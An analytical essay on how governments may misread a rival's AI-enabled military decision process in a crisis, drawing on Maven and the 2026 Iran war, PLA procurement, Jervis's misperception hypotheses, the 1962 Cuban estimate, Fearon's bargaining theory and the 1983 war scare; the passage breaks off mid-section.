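# Misreading a rival's AI-enabled decision process during a crisis

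## AI decision support and crises between states

In a crisis between states, war is a real possibility, but neither side has decided on it. Each government spends much of its effort guessing what its rival wants and how the rival will decide. The second guess depends on who makes the decision, what information reaches that person and who selected it, how soon the decision must be made, and what could still change it. A government that knows these things can tell a deliberate threat from a local commander's blunder, and can direct a warning or concession to someone able to act on it.

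Diplomats and intelligence services have usually tried to understand how a rival makes decisions by studying leaders' careers, doctrine manuals, military exercises and quarrels between ministries. Armed forces now give part of the work of decision-making to AI, software that has learned from data to recognise objects, predict events or write text, which leaves outsiders less to study. An update can change how a headquarters works overnight, and two headquarters can run the same program but trust it to very different degrees. Satellite photographs show neither difference. A government that knows little about a rival's decision process tends to assume that it resembles its own, a habit called mirror imaging. This creates a risk of misperception, a mistaken belief about another state's capabilities, intentions or way of deciding.

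Public knowledge of AI decision support systems comes from officials' speeches, procurement papers and journalism. Evidence on how these systems would affect a crisis between major powers comes mostly from workshops and simulations.

### One report, from sensor to commander

AI decision support is software that uses AI to analyse information, forecast events or propose and rank options, while a person formally decides. The best documented example is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. During a stand-off, a system of this kind might receive a satellite image of a column of missile launchers leaving a rival's garrison.

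People first point the satellite and decide which feeds the system receives. US Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources for Maven in 2024. No staff can look through that much data. An executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the firm's imagery. So a computer-vision model then scans the images and draws a yellow box around any launchers it detects, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label. If the model draws no box, the analyst may never look at the image. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) classes this as an error of omission, in which the user fails to act because the automation gave no alert.

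The software next puts the image on a single map with radar returns, intercepted signals, drone video and the positions of friendly units. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the Maven project, recalled that staffs once spent about 97 percent of their time assembling the data and 3 percent analysing it. Analysts now start with the data already assembled. The program can also propose to them that a radio call and a photographed truck belong to the same unit, a judgement they used to make themselves.

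Someone then has to judge whether the launchers are on exercise, dispersing because their owner fears an attack, or preparing to fire. This assessment can determine the course of a crisis, and less is public about it than about any other step. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the agency that handles American satellite intelligence, told the journalist Katrina Manson that large language models (the technology behind chatbots) can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and find patterns across thousands of detections. An intelligence officer would still be responsible for the assessment, but the software may have written the first draft, which determines the explanation the officer reads first.

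Maven's algorithm can propose and rank the aircraft or weapons available for a strike, and users compare them by time, distance and fuel. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, works through a case in which every target on a ranked list is listed with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of civilian harm. An analyst picks a target, asks for ways to hit it, and asks again when the target is about to move. A military lawyer and the commander then weigh the result. People make the choices, but a system built to plan strikes will offer options such as waiting a day or telephoning the other capital only if somebody designed it to.

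Finally, the commander authorises an option, and a user can order the strike from the same screen. Pentagon policy requires people to select all targets, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026). Rosen and Anderson-Samways accept that a person formally authorises the use of force, but they object that the system has framed the decision before that person is involved.

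A mistake made early in this chain can go uncorrected to the end. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, an American missile hit a girls' school in the town of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children; earlier reports put it above 170. The building had once belonged to the military base next door. It was fenced off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016, and the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. Accounts differ on how much AI contributed. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that officials told the *New York Times* the cause was probably human error, not new technology. Defense One's writer thinks the system let targeting run faster than people could check it. O'Connor cites media accounts that include over-reliance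 on AI among the causes. By late November the Pentagon had still not released its own findings. If Americans with access to leaks could not settle the question in nine months, a foreign intelligence service would have little hope of settling it in the few days of a crisis.

### Reliance and delegation

Reliance is how much weight a state's decision makers give to AI output, at which steps they give it, and how readily they overrule it. Delegation is letting a system act without a person approving the particular act. Officials often reassure the public that there is "a human in the loop", meaning that a person must approve before anything happens. That assurance rules out delegation, but the public can learn almost nothing from it about reliance.

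*How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes a 2024 workshop in which technology and regional experts considered an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan. They had a hypothetical AI assistant that proposed military moves and explained their likely consequences. The experts immediately wanted to know how the assistant worked, and they weighed its advice against that of the people at the table. It became one more voice in the discussion and may even have slowed them down. But the discussion also raised the possibility that an analyst would not dare contradict a system with a great reputation, which one participant compared to having Henry Kissinger in the meeting. Chivvis and Kavanagh concluded that having a person in the loop might not be enough to stop the AI from effectively making the decisions.

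Commanders can also decide how far to rely on an AI system before operators review its suggestions. Israel used a system called Lavender in Gaza to search databases of suspected combatants and suggest targets, and early reports described operators who had only seconds to approve each strike. Kahn and colleagues consider that account likely incorrect. In their reading, the important choice was the level of confidence that commanders had agreed to accept beforehand, so timing the operators' approvals would not have shown how much the military relied on the system.

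People can also rely on a machine too little. In 1988 the combat system of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner. The crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output and shot the aircraft down, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues call such unwarranted distrust algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

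The Pentagon's main directive on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that it does not cover decision support. A rival who reads it closely therefore learns something about what American weapons may do on their own, but very little about how much American officers rely on AI decision support.

### What is in use in 2026

The war with Iran is the largest known use of AI decision support so far. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before Maven, and more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) cites a senior Pentagon official as saying that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. The gains go beyond targeting. *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations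 in Iran* (2026), an Air Force officer's analysis for The Washington Institute, repeats a commander's claim that AI cut the time for a threat warning to reach a cockpit from twenty or thirty minutes to two or three seconds. Much of this evidence comes from people who run the programs and want money for them, so the pace of strikes is better established than how much the software contributed to it. Speed had not decided the war by late November, when Iran was still attacking American forces in the region.

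Even the role of a single component is hard to determine. Maven incorporated Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Central Command used it for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battles. Klare writes that commanders can use the combined system to generate and rank lists of targets, but Defense One describes Claude as a sophisticated interface that does not itself recommend targets. After a dispute with Anthropic over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon moved to replace the model, so anything a foreign intelligence service had learned about Claude's role in American planning was becoming outdated within months.

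Israel has two systems that recommend targets, Lavender and Gospel. Ukraine uses Delta, GisArta and Kropyva to combine battlefield sensor data and offer recommendations. Kahn and colleagues add that most military decision support is still in research and development.

Public evidence about China's military AI decision support comes mainly from procurement requests. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, published in 2023 and 2024. Some ask for help with targeting. Others, which are more unusual and matter more in a crisis, ask for software to forecast unrest and political tension from news, social media and business data, and to help commanders plan a response to "major international and domestic events". The researchers think the PLA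 wants such tools partly because it distrusts its own officers' judgement. The requests do not show what contractors delivered or which units adopted it. Reuters, after its own review of patents and procurement records, called the extent of deployment a state secret, and NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* treats AI-enabled battlefield command as a distant prospect. CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026) describes an AI agent for battalion commanders, but the account is second-hand.

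Chinese public statements differ on how much AI should decide. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) counted articles in the *PLA Daily*, the military's official newspaper, that said outright that a human commander keeps the final decision, and found 45 in 2018 and 153 in 2025. Lim treats the count as evidence of an official position, not of what officers privately believe. In the same month, a Ukrainian news report, Сизов (2026), *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах*, described an article by a Chinese major general who wants AI to automate decisions in real time. An American analyst could conclude from these sources that the PLA is either cautious or reckless.

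### Accidental and inadvertent escalation

A conflict can escalate without anybody wanting it to. Accidental escalation follows from an act that leaders did not intend, such as a malfunction or an unauthorised strike. For example, a coastal battery's software might misidentify a patrol boat and fire without orders. Inadvertent escalation follows from a deliberate act when those responsible do not foresee its effect on the other side. A commander might approve a strike on a radar because the software ranks it as the top target, since destroying it would open a safe route for aircraft. If the radar also warns the rival's leaders of nuclear attack, and the software's data omit this, those leaders would conclude that they are being blinded before a first strike.

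Delegating decisions to AI mostly raises the risk of accidental escalation, since the machine can act before anyone objects. Relying heavily on AI can lead to inadvertent escalation even where a person approves every step. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) similarly says that insecure, badly trained or misapplied systems can put bad information into a decision and so lead to inadvertent escalation. CSET also describes a deliberate route, in which leaders discover that an opponent has compromised one of their AI systems, doubt that their forces will work or survive, and choose to escalate because war already looks imminent. The victim of a strike sees only the explosion and may be unable to tell which kind of escalation led to it.

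### Three errors

A government can overestimate or underestimate how much a rival relies on AI. If it thinks a machine is running the rival's campaign, it may give up on persuading the people in charge, or rush its own decisions to keep pace. If it thinks officers weigh every move, it may mistake the approval of a list for careful thought. The Iran war is a current example of how such beliefs form. Asia Society's *PLA Watch #18* (2026) noted a rise in PLA commentary on American wartime AI, and in April Liu (2026) reported the *PLA Daily*'s view that AI had for the first time run through the entire cycle of operations, from intelligence to damage assessment. That is a very confident reading, given the American disputes over Claude and Minab. The commentary was also meant to urge the PLA to adopt AI faster, so it may overstate what Chinese analysts really think.

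During a crisis, a government may mistake a fault in a rival's AI system for a deliberate act. In Chivvis and Kavanagh's workshop on a blockade, intelligence indicated that China had taken people out of part of its decision process. The experts taking part could no longer tell whether a person or a program had chosen China's moves, and they found its intentions very hard to read. Chivvis and Kavanagh expect policymakers in that position to assume that the system was designed to act aggressively, even when a fault caused the act. They draw on the political scientist Robert Jervis's argument that people see others' conduct as more coordinated and intentional than it is. A single workshop on an invented crisis cannot show how often real governments would make this mistake. A government could also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a deliberate probe as a malfunction.

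A state in a crisis may send signals that its rival's decision process does not register. States often signal through conduct, such as turning a ship back, keeping a bomber on the ground or leaving a word out of a speech. For such a gesture to count, a sensor or news feed must pick it up, a model must have a category for it, and someone must include it in the assessment. A forecasting tool that relies on headlines would miss a bomber that stays on the ground, because that makes no news. For this reason, Probasco and colleagues argue that Washington may have to rethink how it signals to Beijing if Chinese leaders come to depend on such tools. Lim's work suggests a further obstacle on the human side. Officers who have seen their superiors disappear in purges have reason to report what the leader wants to hear, and any decision support that draws on their reports will inherit that bias. Systems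 that run on sensor data are much less exposed to it. These officers may therefore play down or leave out a foreign gesture of restraint that contradicts what the leader expects.

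## Mirror imaging and other habits of misperception

Leaders' expectations about foreign governments, like those about their own officers, affect what they notice. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Jervis (1968) set out fourteen patterns of error that he found in diplomatic history and experimental psychology. According to the first, decision makers fit new information to the beliefs they already hold, especially when the information is ambiguous and they are confident in those beliefs. Jervis cites an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman tested how quickly people recognised playing cards, some with the colours reversed. People took longer to recognise a red spade than a black one, and some at first mistook the red spade for a normal card.

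Jervis does not think this is stupid, because facts mean little without a theory to sort them, and a person who changed his mind at every odd report would never reach a conclusion. In the 1930s Winston Churchill and Neville Chamberlain each fitted every German move to a settled idea of Hitler, and Churchill's idea turned out to be right. Jervis claims only that governments err more often by clinging to a view than by dropping it too soon.

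Several of the other hypotheses concern how a government sees a rival. It usually overestimates the rival's hostility. It also overestimates how centralised and planned the rival's conduct is, because it sees the finished policy and not the quarrels and muddled instructions behind it. In the late 1880s, American and German agents in Samoa behaved provocatively while Washington and Berlin were trying to settle a dispute. Each government assumed that its own agents were obeying instructions and that the other side's agents were carrying out official policy, so both grew more suspicious.

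Governments also overrate their influence. When a rival does what they want, they credit their pressure, as American representatives did when the new Bolshevik government changed its position after American protests. When a rival does something unwelcome, they attribute it to the rival's own motives and seldom consider that it might be afraid of them.

Jervis supported these hypotheses with historical examples and laboratory studies of individuals. He did not count how often governments avoided the errors, and he warned that findings about individuals apply to organisations only with great care. His 1976 book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, tests the ideas on nineteenth- and twentieth-century European history. None of the misjudgements in that history involved software, so applying Jervis's ideas to AI is an inference.

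Mirror imaging is related to these habits. Jervis noted that people's experience of their own political system partly determines what they can recognise in another. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer (1999) describes how an analyst who does not know how a foreign official will act fills the gap by assuming the official will do what an American would do in the same position. Heuer, who wrote the articles behind the book for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986, accepts that an analyst sometimes has nothing better to go on. The assumption becomes a problem when readers can no longer distinguish it from evidence.

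### The estimate of September 1962

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union sharply increased its arms deliveries to Cuba. On 19 September American intelligence agencies concluded in the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962) that Moscow mainly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attempt to overthrow it. They granted that installing medium- and intermediate-range nuclear missiles in Cuba would bring Moscow a considerable military advantage, but judged the step incompatible with Soviet practice and thought a submarine base more likely. On 14 October an American spy plane photographed the missile sites.

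Sherman Kent, who ran the office that produced the estimate, defended its reasoning in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964). Agents and refugees had sent in more than a thousand reports over six months. The CIA's inspector general later found eight that might have pointed to strategic missiles, but none of them had arrived by 19 September. The analysts therefore reasoned from the Soviet record. Moscow had been cautious in earlier crises, and the analysts assumed its leaders knew how furious Americans were about a communist government in Cuba. They concluded that Moscow would not run so great a risk there. Kent summarized the mistake as "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake".

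Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, an article in the CIA's journal, argues that Kent's analysts were mirror imaging when they pictured the Soviet leader as "essentially a Russian-speaking Western rational actor" with a good understanding of American public opinion. Smith finds no sign that anybody checked whether real Soviet leaders had that understanding. Khrushchev in fact calculated that Washington would not dare to act against the missiles in Cuba once they were operational, a possibility the drafters had not considered.

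Smith's diagnosis needs some qualification. Kent's analysts studied Soviet conduct and tried to adopt a Soviet point of view, as American estimators had done before, rather than simply asking what an American would do. The Hoover Institution quotes an earlier estimate whose drafters thought Soviet bases unlikely "for some time to come" because their value "in Soviet eyes" would not outweigh the risks. The analysts of 1962 borrowed one narrow assumption from their own side, that Moscow could see American anger as clearly as they could. This fits another of Jervis's hypotheses, that people who make no secret of their intentions tend to assume others perceive those intentions correctly.

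John McCone, the director of the CIA, disagreed with his estimators and told a National Security Council group on 10 August that the Soviets would risk putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. Later that month, American intelligence discovered Soviet anti-aircraft batteries on the island. The CIA's *Cuban Missile Crisis Redux* quotes McCone's remark that they "aren't there to protect the cane workers". Kent's analysts thought the batteries were there to protect Castro, while McCone thought they were there because nuclear missiles would follow. Jervis's last hypothesis is that people overlook how often evidence for their own theory fits another theory equally well. The batteries fitted both theories, so they should not have made anyone more confident in either.

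Kent also wondered how information reached Khrushchev. The Soviet ambassador in Washington had probably sensed the American mood and may have reported it, but the Kremlin may have ignored such reports because it trusted stolen documents more than an embassy's reading of newspapers and speeches. Kent admitted that American analysts knew little about this and warned that they could not learn what a Soviet ambassador did by studying the American ambassador in Moscow. Similarly, an American analyst cannot learn how much weight Chinese commanders give an AI forecast by observing how much American commanders give one.

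### What the habits predict about AI

A government prone to mirror imaging will assume that its rival shares its safeguards. An American officer who is used to analysts confirming each label and lawyers reviewing each strike will tend to assume that a Chinese headquarters does something similar. If a Chinese missile then lands close to an American ship, the officer will assume that someone reviewed the decision to fire it. The officer may make the same mistake about speed. If one side's staff needs half a day to turn a warning into a plan, it will expect its rival to need half a day too, even if the rival's software can draft the plan in minutes. Conversely, a force that has learned to respond within an hour may take a slower rival's silence as a refusal to answer.

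A government that already thinks its rival is ruthless makes a different mistake. It will expect the rival to hand decisions to machines, and will treat ambiguous evidence as confirmation. For example, it might see a contract for automated command software and conclude that the rival has already delegated the decision to fire. Suspicion can also shape what intelligence a government collects. Through the RYaN programme, begun in 1981, the Soviet Union told its intelligence officers abroad to look for signs of the attack that its leaders feared.

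A government that assumes central control will mistake a software fault for an order. In the Samoan case, each capital believed that its own agents were following instructions. A government whose system has malfunctioned may likewise believe that the system followed instructions and deny the incident in good faith. Its rival, certain that somebody ordered the act, will treat the denial as a lie. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* describes people as hard-wired by evolution to see intention where there is none, but it does not test the idea on governments.

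A government that overrates its influence on a rival would misjudge which of its actions work. Suppose it sends a carrier group as a warning, and the rival's strikes then slacken because the rival's targeting software has lost a data feed. The government will credit the carrier group and send another next time. If the strikes intensify instead, it will blame the rival's aggression and may never ask whether the rival's software had classified the carrier group as preparation for an attack.

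Mirror imaging predicts that a government will overestimate a rival's safeguards, while the hostile image predicts that it will underestimate them. This is a weakness in the theory, because anyone free to choose between the two afterwards can explain every possible mistake. They can be reconciled if they apply to different kinds of questions. Few leaders have a firm opinion about how a foreign brigade staff checks a target list, so they rely on their own experience. Most have an opinion about whether a rival government is reckless, and they use it to judge that government's motives. A government could then believe both that its rival's staff work is as careful as its own and that its rival's leaders would happily let a machine start a war.

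### How American and Chinese analysts describe each other

Published texts are only a partial test of these predictions. They show what specialists and officials chose to write, mostly in peacetime, and officials may write to persuade. Private briefings for leaders would be better evidence, but they are secret.

American specialists mostly say the Chinese military (PLA) wants more from AI than it can yet get. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) calls the PLA's aspirations "clear but untested" and contrasts them with American operations against Venezuela and Iran. Stokes (2024) told a congressional commission about both the risks of Chinese military AI and the obstacles that could hold it back. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* contrasts similar obstacles with Chinese doctrine, which expects the armed forces to modernise in three overlapping phases, acquiring machinery, then information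 technology, then AI. Chinese writers call the AI phase "intelligentisation". Chinese commentators, including Xi Jinping, have also said that the PLA lacks the people and organisation it needs for its most ambitious plans.

Very little of this research is mirror imaging. The researchers read Chinese texts and look for Chinese reasons, as Probasco and colleagues did when they suggested that the PLA wants decision tools partly because it distrusts its own officers. They also do not describe a rival that recklessly gives its decisions to machines. But these researchers are specialists, and in a crisis the judgement would be made by officials who may never have read their work.

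Chinese official statements are closer to the hostile image. Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) quotes a defence ministry spokesperson, Jiang Bin, who was asked about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI. Jiang said that weapons must stay under human control to avoid "technological runaway". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs likewise says that a human must always bear final responsibility. These statements present China as the careful power, whereas mirror imaging would lead Beijing to assume that the Americans were equally careful.

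This does not show that Jiang misperceived anything. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was real, and a neutral observer might also have worried. Better evidence of bias would be a Chinese text that weighed the dispute against the Pentagon's own rules on human judgement in the use of force, then dismissed those rules without giving a reason. A press conference answer is too short to show how the speaker weighed the two.

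The *PLA Daily*'s view that the Americans had used AI throughout their cycle of operations against Iran looks more like a product of habit. Chinese doctrine predicts intelligentised war, and the newspaper found an example of it in this campaign. Jervis would say that its writers saw what they expected. Kania (2020) adds that the PLA has long measured itself against the American military, which it often calls the "powerful adversary", and fears falling further behind. But American officials had boasted about the speed of the campaign, and the newspaper wanted Chinese officers to adopt AI faster. Either could also explain the article, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

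Mirror imaging is easiest with phrases that both governments use. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) reports that the Chinese account of Xi's visit to the White House in September 2026 affirmed that AI "must be kept under human control". In November the two leaders agreed that people should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI, but *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how. An American reader is likely to picture an officer who can refuse a machine's advice.

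When Chinese officials refer to human control of military AI, they may mean control led by the Communist Party. Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026) identify this as one principle in the Chinese debate, which they mapped across official, military and academic sources in *China and the Ethics of Military AI*. Lonergan observes that Beijing worries about AI as a danger to the Party's rule as well as to international security. Beijing might therefore treat an officer who overruled a system against the Party's wishes as a failure of control, while Washington would take the same act as evidence that a person was in charge. Nobody has shown that American officials confuse the two meanings, but the joint wording makes it easy to do so.

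The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. A speaker at an event that Brookings (2025) transcribed recalled that the lack of shared definitions had limited how precisely participants could understand each other. In response, the American and Chinese teams each wrote a glossary, and Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* presents the American one. Even the word AI causes difficulty. The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Military Implications* (2019) covers machines that may "mimic, augment, or displace" human intelligence. A promise about AI in that sense applies both to a tool that advises a commander, where the issue is reliance, and to one that replaces him, where the issue is delegation.

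Jervis hypothesises that governments explain a rival's unwelcome conduct by the rival's own motives and overlook their part in provoking it. Specialists on both sides, though not speaking for their governments, also do better than he would predict at seeing the other's fear and their own country's part in causing it. Kania, an American, traces the Chinese effort largely to fear of American strength. Xiao, writing from Tsinghua in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, says that Chinese industrial programmes and investment abroad made American policymakers wary.

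The public record has no case of one power mistaking a fault in the other's military AI for an order, so there is no public evidence to test the prediction about central control. Fear of such a mistake is widespread, though. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports a joint warning from American and Chinese experts that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, Washington or Beijing might have minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. CNAS hopes that talks can help each side tell accidents from intended uses. Party-led control could make this harder, because Beijing's insistence that the Party controls its weapons gives Americans more reason to believe that the Party ordered whatever those weapons do.

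### Private information as a rival explanation

Governments could misjudge each other's AI without any of these habits. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states ever fight when war costs both sides something. Suppose two states dispute something worth $100, each has an even chance of winning all of it, and a war would cost each of them $20. War is then worth $30 to each state, its expected winnings of $50 minus the $20 cost. Both do better with any peaceful split that gives each more than $30.

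Let *p* be the probability that state A wins a war, and let *c*A and *c*B be the costs of war to A and B as shares of the prize. Both states prefer peace if A's share lies between *p* − *c*A and *p* + *c*B. This range disappears if both are too optimistic about winning. In Fearon's example, the prize is $100 and war costs each state $20. If each is certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no division of the $100 can satisfy both. A bargain becomes impossible once both states put their own chances above 70 percent.

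Fearon argues that rational governments can disagree only if each knows something the other does not, because strictly rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate. They could avoid a war by sharing what they know, but both have reasons to mislead. A state may exaggerate its strength to win concessions, or hide it so that the enemy cannot prepare.

His example is the war of 1904 between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders believed they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its untested army had improved. It could not reveal this without losing the advantage, and the Russians would have had no reason to believe a boast. The case should caution anyone reassured by the phrase "clear but untested". Americans can infer little from a lack of combat experience about how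 well Chinese decision support works, and Beijing may prefer to keep it that way.

Military AI fits Fearon's account closely. Outsiders cannot directly observe how well a system works or how far commanders trust it, though both affect who would win. A government may advertise the speed of its AI to deter a rival, but it has good reason to hide the AI's data sources and confidence levels, since an enemy who knew them could try to deceive the system. Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson find that Chinese writers use ambiguity deliberately, to balance international cooperation against national security.

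Fearon's argument also explains why assurances about human control convey so little. In his model, a costless announcement doesn't change how the other state acts. A government that had delegated a great deal would promise human control as readily as one that had delegated nothing, so a rational reader learns almost nothing from the promise. To be informative, a claim needs a costly signal behind it, an act whose consequences would probably deter a state from taking it if the claim were false.

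The Cuban case supports both explanations. Heitchue (2022) describes how Soviet planners kept the deployment secret from the spring of 1962 under strict need-to-know rules. Commentary's *The Missiles of October* cites a Soviet statement of 11 September that Moscow had no need to station nuclear weapons abroad. Kent's main defence was the lack of evidence, which is what successful concealment produces, so Smith is too quick to find nothing in Kent's account to suggest that Soviet deception misled the analysts. Secrecy left the analysts without direct evidence, and they relied on an untested assumption about Moscow. McCone had much the same reports but made a different assumption. Fearon's concept of private information cannot explain a disagreement between people who know the same things. He would class it as bounded rationality, the limits of human reasoning about a complex problem.

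Giving people in two countries an identical file on a third country's AI systems would be the most direct way to test whether secrecy or mirror imaging causes misreadings. The two groups' estimates should converge if the cause is secrecy, but stay apart if it is mirror imaging, with each group's estimate leaning towards its own country's practice.

Comparing errors across many real cases would help distinguish mirror imaging from Fearon's account. If mirror imaging is the cause, a state that relies heavily on AI will overestimate how much others rely on it, and a cautious state will underestimate it. Under Fearon's account, a state's own reliance on AI should not affect its estimate after controlling for the information it has, because a rational observer allows for bluffing and secrecy.

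A third test is how observers respond to a disclosure. Suppose a government let foreign officers watch its staff overrule a system during an exercise. Rational observers would revise their estimates, while those with a fixed image of the government as hostile would dismiss the exercise as staged. Jervis adds that people can explain away contradictory evidence more easily when it arrives piece by piece than when it arrives all at once. The manner of disclosure should therefore matter much more if he is right than if Fearon is.

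Archives can show which alternatives analysts considered and why they rejected them, as Kent's essay does for 1962. But archives usually open decades too late to help with a current rival.

On present evidence, secrecy accounts for more of the uncertainty between Washington and Beijing than habits of misperception do. Both sides conceal a great deal, and specialists' writing doesn't consistently assume that the rival works the way their own side does. Habit could matter more in a crisis, when leaders would face the same secrets with less time and a habitual guess would be quick to make.

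### Treating the opponent as wholly alien

Assuming that a rival thinks nothing like oneself can be just as dangerous as mirror imaging. Kent described an intelligence service that set up a team to imitate the Kremlin and staffed it partly with former communists. The team soon produced "impeccable Marxist solutions" to Soviet problems that no actual Soviet leader would have considered. Its members had learned to imitate an ideology, but Soviet leaders did not simply follow that ideology.

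Kent was equally wary of the worst-case estimate, which lists every terrible thing an adversary could do and supposes it may do them all. Readers either stop paying attention or become frightened and make a drastically wrong decision. A government that believes its rival's machines are in charge risks the second reaction. It sees no point in sending a message or offering a pause because it thinks nobody on the other side could respond, and striking first begins to look prudent.

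Khrushchev's motive was understandable. Smith, drawing on the historian John Lewis Gaddis, writes that Khrushchev thought the United States was aggressive and feared losing Cuba to an invasion. Kent's analysts had already identified that fear as the main reason for the build-up, but they were wrong about the means he would choose. If they had treated him as an inscrutable fanatic, they would have missed his motive too.

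An American who assumed that Chinese officers just obey their machines would overlook how often the *PLA Daily* insists that a commander must decide, as well as concerns that the two governments share. Lonergan quotes a 2021 Chinese position paper warning that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation", and finds that both countries worry about AI in decisions on nuclear weapons. Chinese official texts may be partly propaganda, which is a reason to look for evidence of what the military does, but not to assume the opposite of what the texts say.

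Jervis advised decision makers to write down in advance what evidence would count against their view, so that they notice it when it appears. He also advised them to assign someone to try to prove the unpopular theory, preferably someone who believes it. In 1962 several ships with unusually large hatches sailed for Cuba riding high in the water, which meant their cargo was bulky but light. He thought only someone trying to show that Moscow would take great risks was likely to have noticed. He conceded that these measures use up resources and cause dissension.

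Analysts assessing a rival's use of AI could label the origin of each assumption. For example, an American assessment might include the sentence "the Chinese commander will review the target list before firing". The drafter should mark whether this assumption comes from a Chinese exercise, a Chinese regulation or American procedure. If it comes from American procedure, the drafter should also say how the conclusion would change if the assumption were false. A language model drafting the assessment would need the same check, since it may have learned the same habits of misperception from human writing.

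Smith stresses that good intentions are not enough. Kent called seeing the world through the other side's eyes the first rule of estimating, but his office still got Cuba wrong. Smith thinks checking the assumption about American anger might have led Washington to state that anger plainly to Moscow. He leaves open whether the check would have changed anyone's view of Khrushchev, but the analysts could at least have told their readers that the forecast depended on that assumption.

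## The 1983 war scare

In 1983, Moscow and Washington misread each other again, as they had in the Cuban crisis of 1962, and by then the Soviet side was using a computer to help assess the threat. Some Soviet officials suspected that NATO, the American-led alliance, was preparing a surprise nuclear attack, which it was not. American analysts then concluded that the alarm in Moscow was mostly propaganda, and they were at least partly wrong. Historians call the episode the war scare and still disagree about how dangerous it was. The evidence comes from declassified American reports, the archives of the Soviet Union's former allies, and participants' recollections. Scholars have never had general access to the archives of the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, so the record is thinnest on what Soviet leaders told each other.

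### Why Moscow expected an attack

The Soviet commanders of the early 1980s had come of age during the Second World War and remembered the German surprise attack of June 1941. They now faced an American president, Ronald Reagan, who was expanding his nuclear forces and openly hoped Soviet communism would collapse. In March 1983 Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and announced a plan for missile defence. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard, and relations worsened.

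Soviet planners worried especially about the Pershing II, a missile that the United States was about to base in West Germany. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's report *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), they estimated that it would cut the warning of a strike on Moscow to about eight minutes. The missile's range was 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from the planned bases, but Warsaw Pact sources put it at 2,500.

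Soviet war plans had also long included an attack launched from a large training exercise, and in 1968 Moscow had used exercises as cover for moving troops into Czechoslovakia. Warsaw Pact exercises therefore always showed NATO attacking in the same way. Mirror imaging can make a rival look safer than it is, but here it made NATO look more dangerous because Soviet officers assumed it shared their plan for a surprise attack.

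### What officers abroad had to report

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, who then ran the KGB and became Soviet leader in November 1982, told his officers that their main task was to detect any preparation for a nuclear strike. The National Security Archive (2018), a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents, found the text of his speech in a Ukrainian archive. The effort was called RYaN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack", though some documents add the word for "surprise" and call it VRYaN. Officials used the name for both the reporting they demanded from officers abroad and the computer analysis at headquarters.

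In a standing order of February 1983, KGB headquarters explained the reporting by its belief that seven to ten days would pass between NATO's preliminary decision to attack and the strike itself. During that time Western governments would have to move leaders, supplies and money, and a KGB officer might notice this without stealing a war plan. The order set seven immediate tasks and thirteen longer-term ones. Officers were to find out where leaders would shelter, how much blood the blood banks held and what church leaders were doing. Stations had to report every two weeks even if they had nothing new, which the KGB had never required before.

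Later instructions added banks, post offices and slaughterhouses. Simon Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) describes an East German list from November 1984 that included full car parks at the White House, officials abruptly leaving dinners, and museums closing to evacuate their collections.

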